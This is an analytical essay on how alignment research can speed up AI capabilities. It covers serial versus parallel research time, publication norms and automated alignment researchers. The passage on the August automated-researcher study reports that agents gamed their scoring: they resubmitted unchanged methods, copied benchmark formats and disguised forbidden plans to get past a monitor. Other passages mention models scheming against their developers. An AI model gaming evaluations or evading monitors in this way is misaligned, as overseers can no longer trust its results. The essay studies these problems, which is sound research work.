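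Demand for safety knowledge is growing. OpenAI required alignment tests before using Astra inside the company, and it uses significant computing power to monitor the model's tool use. Such a company would gain from a quicker audit or a monitor that needs less computing power, even if neither made any model more capable. Longer tasks also increase demand, because they turn rare errors into frequent failures.

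Demand for alignment knowledge is separate from its usefulness for improving models. A developer who cares only about capability could do nothing with the fact that a particular model praises Anthropic's researchers, however much the market for audits grew. The same developer could immediately use OpenAI's findings about silent reasoning. Most of the knowledge from propensity tests is closer to the first example, while the simulators behind those tests are closer to the second.

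By this standard, some alignment knowledge is itself hard to use for improving capability, especially facts about the faults of one model. Those facts lose most of their value when the developer replaces the model, and auditors have to start again. A finding that holds for every model would protect people for longer, but such a general finding is usually about how models learn or compute, which is what capability developers want to know. Knowledge of what people value might escape this trade-off, because it is general but mostly about people.

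## Whether the spillover changes the pace of AI progress

A company can build a finding from alignment research into its models without bringing very capable AI noticeably closer. How much sooner it arrives depends on how much the finding speeds up progress and how long other people would have taken to reach it. Suppose a finding makes progress 1% faster, and another team would have reached it a year later. After that year, the field is 1% of a year, or about four days, ahead of where it would have been. If nobody else would have found it for ten years, the gain is about five weeks.

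Reaching advanced AI sooner is more dangerous if people would have used the lost time to make AI safer. But some researchers think delay can be dangerous too, because developers keep adding chips in the meantime, and a late breakthrough could then cause a sudden jump in what AI can do. So alignment knowledge could transfer easily to improving AI but hardly change when advanced AI arrives, or it could bring that date forward without making anyone less safe.

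### Too few people to matter

In 2023 Steiner guessed that about 300 people worked on alignment and about 300,000 on AI as a whole, a thousand times as many. If that ratio is right, an alignment researcher might reasonably assume that any side effects of her work will be too small to noticeably change the pace of AI progress.

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023) how much researchers should worry about such side effects. One participant in the discussion thought they should hardly worry, because many people are trying to get better performance out of training and find it hard, so someone working on a different problem is unlikely to do it by accident. On this view, publishing an interpretability result greatly helps the tiny field of interpretability but adds almost nothing to the huge effort to improve performance.

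The record fits this fairly well. Research on induction heads probably saved the designers of H3 and Hyena some time, but they would probably have found the recall problem anyway. Christiano thought his early work on RLHF and language models had brought powerful AI forward by only a few days, though Habryka estimated ChatGPT's effect at 8 to 16 weeks.

Another participant replied that researchers should be considered as a group. Almost no individual accounts for even 0.1% of AI progress, but norms about what a whole field publishes might change the speed of that progress by around 10%, or about a year over a decade. The 10% is a guess, and it looks high given how few advances anyone has traced to interpretability. The participant also argued that people can influence capabilities without trying to, citing the independent writer Gwern, whom several deep learning researchers had named as an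 influence.

### Steiner's smaller crowd

Steiner thinks alignment researchers compete with far fewer people than the size of the field suggests. He uses the example of someone who works on robustness as a step towards alignment, and narrows down that person's competitors in stages.

1. Only some AI researchers study robustness. ICML, a leading machine learning conference, had about 50 papers on it in deep learning in 2022, so one good paper is about a fiftieth of a year's work there.
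2. Many of those papers offer a simple trick for today's products. Alignment researchers expect very capable AI, so they look for the kind of robustness that such a system would need.
3. Very few other people are looking for that, and Steiner guesses that the effective crowd is about ten.

If he is right, one researcher might do a tenth of the relevant work on this kind of robustness. If this topic were 1% of what developers need for very capable AI, her share of the whole would be 0.1%, which is small but about 300 times as large as an equal share among 300,000 people.

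Steiner's figure of ten did not come from a count, and it is probably out of date. He thought the number was small because most AI research wasn't aimed at the distant future. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 post, already described exponential growth in the money and attention going into AI capabilities. The more people work on very capable AI, the sooner one of them will independently reach any given finding.

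His argument about timing has held up better. Alignment researchers tend to take powerful AI seriously before there is money in it, so they can reach a method years before commercial researchers look for it, as Christiano did with RLHF. With a longer lead, it is less likely that someone else would soon have made the same finding. Soares similarly thinks that unusual research seldom speeds up AI, but has a large effect when it does, because nobody else is about to have the same idea.

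### Technologies that unlock one another

Steiner pictures research as a game in which unlocking one technology makes those that depend on it easier to unlock. Some of the most advanced technologies are good or bad forms of superintelligent AI. As soon as any player unlocks one of these, the hastiest researchers start to build it. Some players want to unlock as much as possible out of curiosity, some want profit, some want the nearest superintelligence, good or bad, and some want the good kind but find it hard to coordinate.

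A strong player should take the shortest route to a good technology that doesn't pass too close to a bad one. A weak player, who cannot choose the route for everyone, should work out where mainstream research is heading and look for work that would favour the good technologies once research gets there.

Steiner drew this picture partly because he disliked scoring research by how much it helps alignment for each unit of capabilities. A ratio measures what a finding does now, while the picture also includes what it makes possible. Suppose a researcher finds a way to read a model's beliefs from its internal activity. Others could use it to build a lie detector or a cheaper way to train reasoning. Which they build first depends on who is working on AI at the time, so the same finding could be good in one year and bad in another.

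A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post argued that knowledge of neural networks has no separate branches for building strong AI and for aiming it, just as quantum mechanics has none for reactors and bombs. The commenter expects anyone who solves alignment to have worked out most of what strong AI requires along the way, since aiming a strong system is probably harder than creating one. If this is true, Steiner's strong player has no good move, and only secrecy or delay would help. RLHF is evidence against the commenter's view, at least for weak systems, because developers learned to aim models without finding out much about how they work.

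### Soares on lost calendar time

Researchers often defend dual-use work by saying that it helps alignment more than it helps capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika make this defence measurable by proposing that research should improve the balance between the two, although they add that avoiding general capability gains altogether would be more cautious. Soares thinks that in most such cases the research does more harm than good, because the two gains can't be measured on the same scale.

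In his simplified example, aligning a very capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in chunks of five years each. The other 100 consist of four chunks that each take 25 years however many people join in, so the research takes at least 25 years even if four people work on these chunks at the same time.

Suppose very capable AI is 26 years away, and a piece of research completes all 900 person-years of the work that can be done in parallel but also brings that date forward by two years. The researchers have then done nine-tenths of the labour, but they fail because the remaining work needs 25 years and they have only 24.

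The result depends on the assumption that parallel labour is plentiful and unbroken time is scarce. To show how much this assumption matters, the table varies the number of people on the parallel work and gives how far away AI must originally have been for alignment to finish in time. Another four people work on the serial chunks in every case.

| People on the parallel work | Without the dual-use research | With it |
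|---|---|---|
| 180 | 25 years | 27 years |
| 20 | 45 years | 27 years |

With 180 people, the parallel work takes only five years, so saving that work has no benefit and the lost time does harm. With 20 people, it takes 45 years, and the same research does much more good than harm. The benefit and harm are equal at about 33 people. Soares is in effect claiming that the field is, or will be, large enough for the research to do more harm than good.

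Even then, losing the two years changes the outcome only if AI would otherwise have arrived between 25 and 27 years from now. If it is 40 years away, the serial work can be finished despite the loss, and if it is 10 years away, the work would not be finished in time anyway. In practice, a half-finished theory may still help, so each lost year probably does some harm over a wider range of dates. But the argument is strongest for people who think the time available is close to the time required. Someone who expects very capable AI within a few years can use it only by assuming that the serial chunks are much shorter than 25 years.

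Soares says his view is more complex than the example, but he expects unbroken time to be the scarce resource. Observing how current models behave is mostly parallel work, because many people can do it at once. He thinks theory is mostly serial, and that a field sometimes has to wait for a new generation of researchers who learned its half-right ideas young enough to replace those ideas. He doubts that a field could go through this three times in five years, however many people joined it. He is more willing to accept the risk from agent foundations because he thinks most of its progress is serial and few machine learning engineers would rush to use a leaked result.

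The growth of automated research supports half of Soares's assumption. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI systems worked on ten known alignment failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools could measure. That sounds like his parallel work, and it is getting cheaper. According to the paper, the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, which sounds like his serial work. If AI systems learn to do serial work too, they might get through 25 years of human thought much faster, and the assumption would fail.

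Faster progress also reduces the help that safety researchers can get from AI systems. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if progress doubles in speed, developers replace each generation of models in half the time, so researchers have half as long to use it. This affects parallel work as well, so Soares's example may understate the harm from speed. A pause can also add safety work. The model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that a company at full speed uses half its computing power for capability research and 5% for safety, and that the final stretch to AI that surpasses human experts takes 18 months. If safety research continued at the same rate during a six-month pause in capability research, the company would do a third more safety research before reaching that point. In the model, delay has a drawback as well as a benefit, so a slower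 final stretch isn't automatically safer.

By the same arithmetic, a spillover that shortened those 18 months by one month would remove about an eighteenth of the safety work. If safety research is worth more near the end because researchers can study the dangerous systems directly, losing a month ten years earlier would matter much less. Soares would object that in those last months there is no time left for new theory.

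One reader who agreed with Soares added that relative progress is very hard to reason about because most of the ways a piece of work might help alignment lie in the future. People can therefore reach whatever conclusion they like, and will probably conclude that their own work is good. *What just happened?* argues more harshly that "differentially advancing alignment" is hard to tell apart from other aims, such as buying time for later work, which leaves room for deception as well as honest error. It says the boundary between alignment and capabilities research gradually eroded while the alignment community failed to criticise powerful people. Both complaints count against confident defences of dual-use research, although Soares's own numbers are no easier to check.

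### Methods that developers would adopt unasked

*The case for a negative alignment tax* draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same worries. It assumes that competition will drive companies towards more capable AI whatever safety researchers do. Companies will then adopt a method that makes models safer but no more capable only out of goodwill or because of regulation. A method that also makes models more capable will spread without either, because companies that don't use it will fall behind. In the best imaginable case, a method would eliminate the risk of human extinction and improve capabilities so much that nobody could compete without it.

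Many alignment researchers seem open to work that might also advance capabilities. In a survey of more than 100 grant-funded researchers, about 70% disagreed that people should avoid such work, and about 65% disagreed that alignment and capabilities progress are mutually exclusive. The researchers had expected their colleagues to be more hostile to capabilities work than they were. These are the opinions of people who would benefit from a relaxed attitude to dual use, so they are poor evidence about the risk.

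RLHF, the post's main example, does show that developers take up a useful alignment method quickly. The other main example, OpenAI's o1, is weaker. The post cites o1, an early reasoning model that resisted jailbreaks much better than its predecessor, as the strongest evidence that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning improves both safety and ability. But OpenAI has said little about how it trained its reasoning models, and DeepSeek got its early success without rewarding individual steps.

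A commenter on the post separated three things that people mean by an alignment tax:

- the gap in difficulty between the nearest safe form of AI powerful enough to transform society and the nearest dangerous form
- the extra difficulty to expect if such AI is to be safe, compared with building whatever kind is most likely
- the average cost of alignment work to the usefulness of AI.

RLHF made models more useful on average as well as better aligned. It did not show that AI powerful enough to cause a disaster is easier to build in a safe form than in a dangerous one, which is what matters for avoiding disaster. A method could even improve every product while making dangerous AI easier to build.

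Another commenter thought that a company could take the profitable part of a method and leave the rest. If a developer told its raters to reward helpfulness and ignore harmlessness, the model would probably become more useful, at least to people who dislike refusals. InstructGPT's developers told their raters to put helpfulness first during training, and the model became more likely to follow harmful instructions. So developers will voluntarily adopt whatever improves the product, but that may not make the model safe.

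Even if an alignment method improves a model's scores, a company interested only in scores won't choose it when the same money would buy a larger improvement elsewhere. For example, a million dollars spent on the method might raise scores by 1%, while the same million spent on more computing power would raise them by 3%. According to the post, some alignment methods might turn out to be the cheapest way to gain certain abilities, which is possible but so far mostly a hope.

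A safety method that spreads on its own because companies want the capabilities it adds also speeds up AI. The strategy is therefore worthwhile only if the safety gain is large, survives in the version companies use, and covers the failures that matter most. RLHF does not clearly meet any of these conditions, since judges can approve bad answers and a model that behaves well while weak may stop doing so as it becomes stronger. In Soares's terms, a method that mainly corrected everyday faults would add parallel labour but use up serial time.

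### What interpretability researchers should publish

Researchers who accept that there is a trade-off still have to decide what to do with a finding. Hobbhahn and Chan think there is no general answer. They write that interpretability could improve capabilities by revealing an improvement directly, suggesting an idea to someone else, or helping developers test changes faster. They knew of no direct case at the time, but they expected the risk to grow as interpretability succeeds, because tools that explain models better should help with both alignment and capabilities.

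Their usual reasons for publishing are that alignment is hard and needs many people, that outsiders can check the work, and that new researchers and academics need publications for their careers. But nobody can withdraw an idea once it is on the internet, and most readers of a machine learning conference paper care more about capabilities than alignment. So they suggest choosing the audience to fit the risk. From the smallest audience to the largest, the options are a document shared with trusted colleagues, a post on an alignment forum, a public preprint, and a conference paper.

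| Kind of result | Capabilities risk, according to Hobbhahn and Chan |
|---|---|
| Another example of a known kind of circuit | Very low |
| Methods that detect something in a model, such as probes | Lower, because they usually don't suggest a new design |
| A basic insight into how networks store or process information | Higher, because it could change architectures or training |

They add that a few findings probably do most of the good and most of the harm. For example, a breakthrough in understanding how networks pack many features into few neurons might cut the computation transformers need by a factor of ten. Someone who has published five minor results without trouble has therefore learned little about whether a major one would be safe to publish.

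Goodfire's work suggests that detection methods may be riskier than the table implies. Prasad and colleagues used probes, previously a way to detect something in a model, as a cheap source of rewards for training it. Hobbhahn and Chan also warn that publishing a test for deception lets developers train models to pass it, and they recommend keeping some tests in reserve.

Two of the researchers they consulted thought that deciding whether to publish comes too late. Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability, said that if publishing a result would do harm, the researcher should probably have worked on something else. Stephen Casper made much the same point. Nanda also thought beginners worry far too much about this, because a first project without a mentor is very unlikely to produce a real advance of any kind.

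### A closed network and what it would cost

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares says he would endorse a network across organisations whose members share findings freely with one another and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He thinks it matters much more that companies stop publishing direct capabilities research. One reader suggested starting the network with non-disclosure agreements, lists of trusted people and organisations, and a forum off the public internet. MIRI had a stricter policy of keeping its own research private.

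Another reader thought Soares underrated the downside of keeping interpretability research private because he saw it as a search for one big insight. If interpretability is more like a software tool, it will improve only if thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix it. This reader would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years than they would otherwise be, if everyone could then easily look inside their models. Soares would ask what else people could have done with those six months. They disagree mostly about whether understanding models is a theory that a few people could complete in private or a craft that many people must develop.

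Secrecy would also change who builds AI. If only cautious researchers keep their work secret, the fastest systems will increasingly come from people who share everything and expect alignment to happen without special effort. Cautious researchers may also know less about what everyone else is doing and so react to it more slowly. A closed network would also find it hard to recruit academics, who need to publish to keep their jobs. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) suggests that academia may be particularly well suited to mechanistic interpretability.

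### What companies publish and withhold

Companies also keep research secret, but for other reasons. In 2025, DeepSeek published many details of how it trained R1 and its proof verifier, including the formula for the generator's reward. OpenAI and other developers of leading closed models say little about their architectures or training, although OpenAI did release the weights of gpt-oss. These developers are more open about alignment tests. OpenAI, for instance, reported how often Astra could control its chain of thought.

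OpenAI's 2026 study of what makes chains of thought harder to monitor is a difficult case for any publication rule. By Hobbhahn and Chan's standards, publishing it is risky because both engineers and safety teams can use it. But the finding can protect readable reasoning across the industry only if other companies know what to avoid. A trusted network for sharing it would have to include those companies' engineers, who are also most able to use it to make models faster.

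When a company keeps such a finding to itself, it slows down its competitors but not its own work. Soares's proposal depends on members promising not to use what they learn, but a company keeping an ordinary trade secret makes no such promise. Commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan's post disagreed about how much this matters at Anthropic, then the largest publisher of interpretability research. One thought the interpretability team must feel pressure to produce work that helps its colleagues build stronger models. Another thought the team chose its own research directions. Neither had direct evidence, and a company that found its interpretability team useful for capabilities would have a commercial reason not to say so.

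## What the argument implies for researchers, human and automated

A promise not to use a finding for capabilities means something only if the person making it could have used the finding that way. The last of the five steps says that a skilled alignment researcher could, because she is able to do a capabilities researcher's job too. To do that job she would need four things:

- *Knowledge*: what she has learned about how models work and how training changes them.
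- *Skill*: what she can do, such as writing training code or noticing that an experiment has gone wrong.
- *Access*: the computing power, data and unreleased models she can use.
- *Intention*: the work she is willing to do.

The argument's five steps are mostly about knowledge, but the OpenAI team that took RLHF most of the way into products seems to have relied more on skill and access. Someone who can build the software to train a language model can build it to align models or to make them smarter, even if aligning them has taught her nothing about making them smarter.

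A human researcher can hold back only some of four things: her findings, her skill, her access and her intention. She can keep a finding out of print, but she can't forget it, and it may influence the advice she gives colleagues. She takes her skill to any job. Her employer controls most of her access, and she loses it if she leaves. She controls her own intention, so she can refuse or resign if her manager moves her to a capabilities team.

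The company can then hire somebody else, so her refusal may not change much. But a replacement with the same skill takes time to find, and if many researchers refuse, the company has a real problem. The fifth step fairly describes what a human expert could do, but it predicts her actual behavior poorly.

### A researcher that its owner can copy

An automated alignment researcher is an AI system that does alignment research with little human help. Its knowledge and skill are both in its weights, so anyone who copies the weights gets both.

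| | Human researcher | Automated researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | She can keep it private but not forget it | Every copy has it, though the owner can try to remove some by unlearning |
| Skill | Takes years to teach to someone else | Comes with each copy |
| Access | Her employer decides | The owner decides |
| Intention | She can refuse or resign | The owner sets the task, and can retrain a model that refuses |

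Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of such a system, 950 on capabilities and 50 on alignment. It could reverse that split in an afternoon by giving 900 of the capabilities copies new instructions. It could also move the 50 alignment copies to capabilities just as quickly, without any of them resigning.

A developer could train an automated researcher to refuse capabilities work, much as developers train models to refuse to help with weapons. That might stop customers from misusing it, but it would not restrain the developer, who can remove the refusal as easily as add it. Human researchers provide some of the restraint on their own work, but restraint on automated researchers has to come from their owner or whoever regulates the owner.

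### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Several projects in 2026 tested whether AI systems can do alignment research. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks with minimal human help. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examined whether models that already help to build their successors could help alignment researchers as much. Claude agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision and recovered 97% of the performance gap, according to gentic.news, while two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week. The agents' work took 800 compute-hours and cost about $18,000. The agents succeeded at alignment research, but the measure used also rewards ordinary gains in accuracy.

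The largest test, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, came in August and covers ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and reward hacking. The researchers ran the same loop for each one.

1. Four AI agents wrote a survey of published methods.
2. Five automated researchers, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the survey, and each proposed a training method in a short paper.
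3. A monitoring model read the code. It rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The automated researcher trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result.
5. All five saw the scores and the code, and tried again for up to 48 hours.

For each safety benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to perfection that the method closed:

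closed = (*score* − *baseline*) / (1 − *baseline*)

where *baseline* is the untrained model's score. A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half its gap. The automated researchers tried to raise the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another, the ordinary average is 50% but the geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30%. A method that fails to improve any one of the benchmarks scores zero.

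Anthropic reports in its summary that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also improved a benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The best methods mostly held up in Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour.

The study also recruited 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and gave them up to eight hours each to propose a method. They covered seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic's summary reports that, for deception, Claude's method closed 85% of the gap and the human methods closed 20%, but the 20% is an average over six people's methods. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human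 proposal. The humans also could not test and revise their ideas, while the automated figure is the best of about 150 attempts and so benefits from luck. The researchers decline to treat this as a direct comparison.

An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human. Five automated researchers working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the GPUs.

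A separate experiment was closer to how a developer would use such a system. Claude Sonnet 5 had to fix all ten failures in an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. It could write training data but not invent training methods. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The best dataset had about 2,400 examples, and Anthropic calls it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure. That figure overstates the automated researcher's advantage, because the usual procedure has to address much more than these ten failures.

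### How far the results go

TechCrunch's *An Anthropic researcher just gave us a peek at self-improving AI* (2026) used the paper's original title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The current title, which drops "Reliably" and adds "Well-characterized", describes the results better. All ten failures already had benchmarks or automated audits. The researchers did not test whether the gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. They also note that their human participants may not have been the strongest in the field.

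Under the study's capabilities check, a method failed if the trained model did clearly worse than the original on exam questions, school maths or following instructions, but a method that raised those scores would have passed. The check therefore limits the alignment tax but would not stop a capabilities externality. The researchers also concede that a method might have harmed abilities they did not measure.

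A monitor also found that the automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an automated researcher resubmitted an unchanged method and hoped for a luckier score. One described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported method, but the human researchers think a system that tried harder to avoid detection could do much more damage. In a different study, Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do.

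Most of the automated researchers' methods came from published research. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used one known technique, in which a model trains on its own non-sycophantic answers. Without the literature survey, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although this was a single run. Automated researchers can use a published alignment paper within hours. They could do the same with a paper that has an unnoticed use for capabilities, which slightly strengthens the case for choosing a paper's audience carefully.

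### The same company's models at capabilities research

Hardly anything in the August loop is specific to alignment. The system searches the literature, writes training code, runs an experiment and reads a table of scores, as a capabilities engineer does. The software that runs the loop already measures maths and exam performance. If someone moved those tests into the score and used the safety tests as the check, the same system would be doing capabilities research. Anthropic has published the code, so outsiders could try this. The study did not test it, and half an hour of training with no help from a stronger model might not improve a small model's mathematics much.

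Anthropic's reports on its own work suggest that the skills do carry over. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model gets the code and data from a published paper and has to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and human review of that code has become the bottleneck.

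Choosing what to do next is a better test of research ability than writing code. In Anthropic's comparison, as gentic.news summarises it, the best model chose a better next step in a research session than the human did 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic still thinks people are better at deciding which problems matter and when to abandon an approach.

Claude models therefore do both kinds of work. But Anthropic has not published a test that gives one model matched tasks of each kind, and its figures cover only Anthropic. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the section on automated research in an Anthropic risk report and judged that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. It criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey, and said the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating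 all of it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

Even a system equally skilled at both could speed them up by different amounts. The bottleneck in code review is an example of Amdahl's law. If an AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and people do the rest at the old speed, then

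speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

Suppose AI does 60% of capabilities work and 40% of alignment work, in each case ten times as fast as humans would. Capabilities research then goes 2.2 times as fast and alignment research 1.6 times as fast.

These shares are invented, but there are reasons to expect a difference of this kind. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that alignment research is held up mainly by the work of turning vague concerns into precise questions and judging which ones matter. He does not expect AI to replace human judgement in this work within 18 months. In the August study, automated researchers that started from a human's idea did no better than those that chose their own. This is consistent with Africa's argument, because people had already done the part he considers hardest by choosing the ten failures and the benchmarks.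 The study also warns that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, since feedback on capability is easier to get and some alignment failures may appear only after days of work.

Capabilities research often needs large training runs, and adding automated researchers does not supply the chips for them. If alignment research depends more on thinking and less on computing power, a sudden increase in automated researchers would help it more than it would help capabilities research.

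### Should anyone speed up the skills alignment needs?

Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny expect the abundance to help alignment more. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), they consider how people could hand over nearly all safety work to AI systems if they ran out of time to do it themselves. Greenblatt and Stastny favor using the weakest systems able to do the work, because stronger ones are more likely to scheme against their developers and harder to supervise.

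An AI system might be capable enough to be dangerous before it is good enough at safety research. Greenblatt and Stastny list the abilities most likely to be missing: reasoning about confusing concepts, foreseeing safety problems, and making strategic decisions when feedback is poor. Companies have less reason to develop these abilities than coding, so they want researchers to work on them deliberately. AI could then take over safety work earlier relative to more dangerous milestones. Greenblatt and Stastny accept that some general acceleration may be unavoidable, but they are much less keen on making models more useful across the board, which they say would clearly speed up AI progress.

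The LessWrong post about weaknesses common to alignment and capabilities research objects to all such proposals. Its example is the prompt "let's think step by step", which looked like a harmless way to get more careful answers from a model but worked on many kinds of problems and helped inspire new training techniques. DeepSeek's proof verifier is another example, though the post does not mention it. The verifier judges work without an answer key, and it ended up training a stronger model.

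The critic also sees a contradiction in a common defence. Supporters tend to say that these skills are neglected and easy to improve, but when challenged about side effects, they say that companies spend so much on capabilities that an outsider is unlikely to add anything. Both claims can't be true if the skills overlap with general research ability, so supporters can consistently hold both only by denying the overlap. Greenblatt and Stastny suggest some skills that might be separate, such as proofs in the areas of mathematics that a formal safety project needs. Philosophy is the other usual candidate, though the critic doubts that anyone can improve it in isolation.

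Both sides agree that a system skilled at alignment research could not safely take it over if it were sycophantic or dishonest. Greenblatt and Stastny set scheming aside to discuss the rest of the problem. The critic thinks trustworthiness is the tighter bottleneck and would work on it first, since the skill will probably arrive anyway as models improve. The critic's argument seems stronger, because direct work on alignment also helps with the handover, and much of it adds less capability than work on research skill does.

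Researchers could investigate the disagreement about overlap by training a model to reason better about safety questions with no answer key, then measuring how much it also improves on equally open questions about how to build stronger models. If that improvement were a small fraction of the improvement on safety questions, Greenblatt and Stastny's plan would look much safer.

### What a human-level milestone would reveal

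If a developer announces that it has an automated alignment researcher as good as a human one, what the claim means depends on which tasks the developer tested it on. On failures with good benchmarks, the August result already comes close to human performance. Such a system must be a competent machine learning engineer, so its owner should be able to use it for a large part of ordinary capabilities research on the same day. Other companies and governments would be wise to treat the announcement as news about both alignment and capabilities.

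The announcement would be less reliable if the tasks were hard to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) sets aside deliberate sabotage and describes automated research that looks convincing but contains systematic errors. Neither people nor other AI systems notice the errors, and the developer wrongly concludes that its next model is aligned. Capabilities research is less vulnerable to this because a training idea that doesn't work usually leads to a disappointing score. The same system could therefore be reliable at capabilities research and unreliable at alignment research, even if it has the skills for both.

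A good automated alignment researcher is probably also a good capabilities researcher, but a good automated capabilities researcher may be very bad at judging whether an alignment plan is sound.

To measure a gap between the two, evaluators would have to separate the subject of the research from how easily anyone can check it.

| | Alignment research | Capabilities research |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to check** | Reduce sycophancy on several benchmarks | Raise scores on maths benchmarks |
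| **Hard to check** | Decide whether a test captures the danger people fear | Decide which new idea deserves a large training run |

For each cell, they would give one system and a group of human experts the same tasks, time and computing power, let both revise their work, and divide the system's score by the humans'. Suppose the ratios were 1.5 and 1.6 in the top row, where work is easy to check, and 0.5 in both cells of the bottom row, where it is hard to check. The difference would then come from how easy the work is to check. Someone who compared only maths benchmarks with judgements about danger would see 1.6 against 0.5 and wrongly conclude that automated alignment research lags badly. A lower ratio for alignment within each row would be evidence of a gap specific to alignment.

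Companies have not published the figures needed to fill in the table. Anthropic's percentages are shares of different things: 97% of a performance gap, 80% of code and 64% of decisions. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. They propose other measures, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour.

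The bottom row is the hardest to score, because the experts may be wrong too. Greenblatt and Stastny suggest using problems from fields where people have since worked out the answers, and keeping those answers out of the system's training data. They also suggest asking the system to reproduce findings that organisations such as MIRI never published. Because MIRI kept its research private, its findings may be among the few test answers that no model has been trained on.
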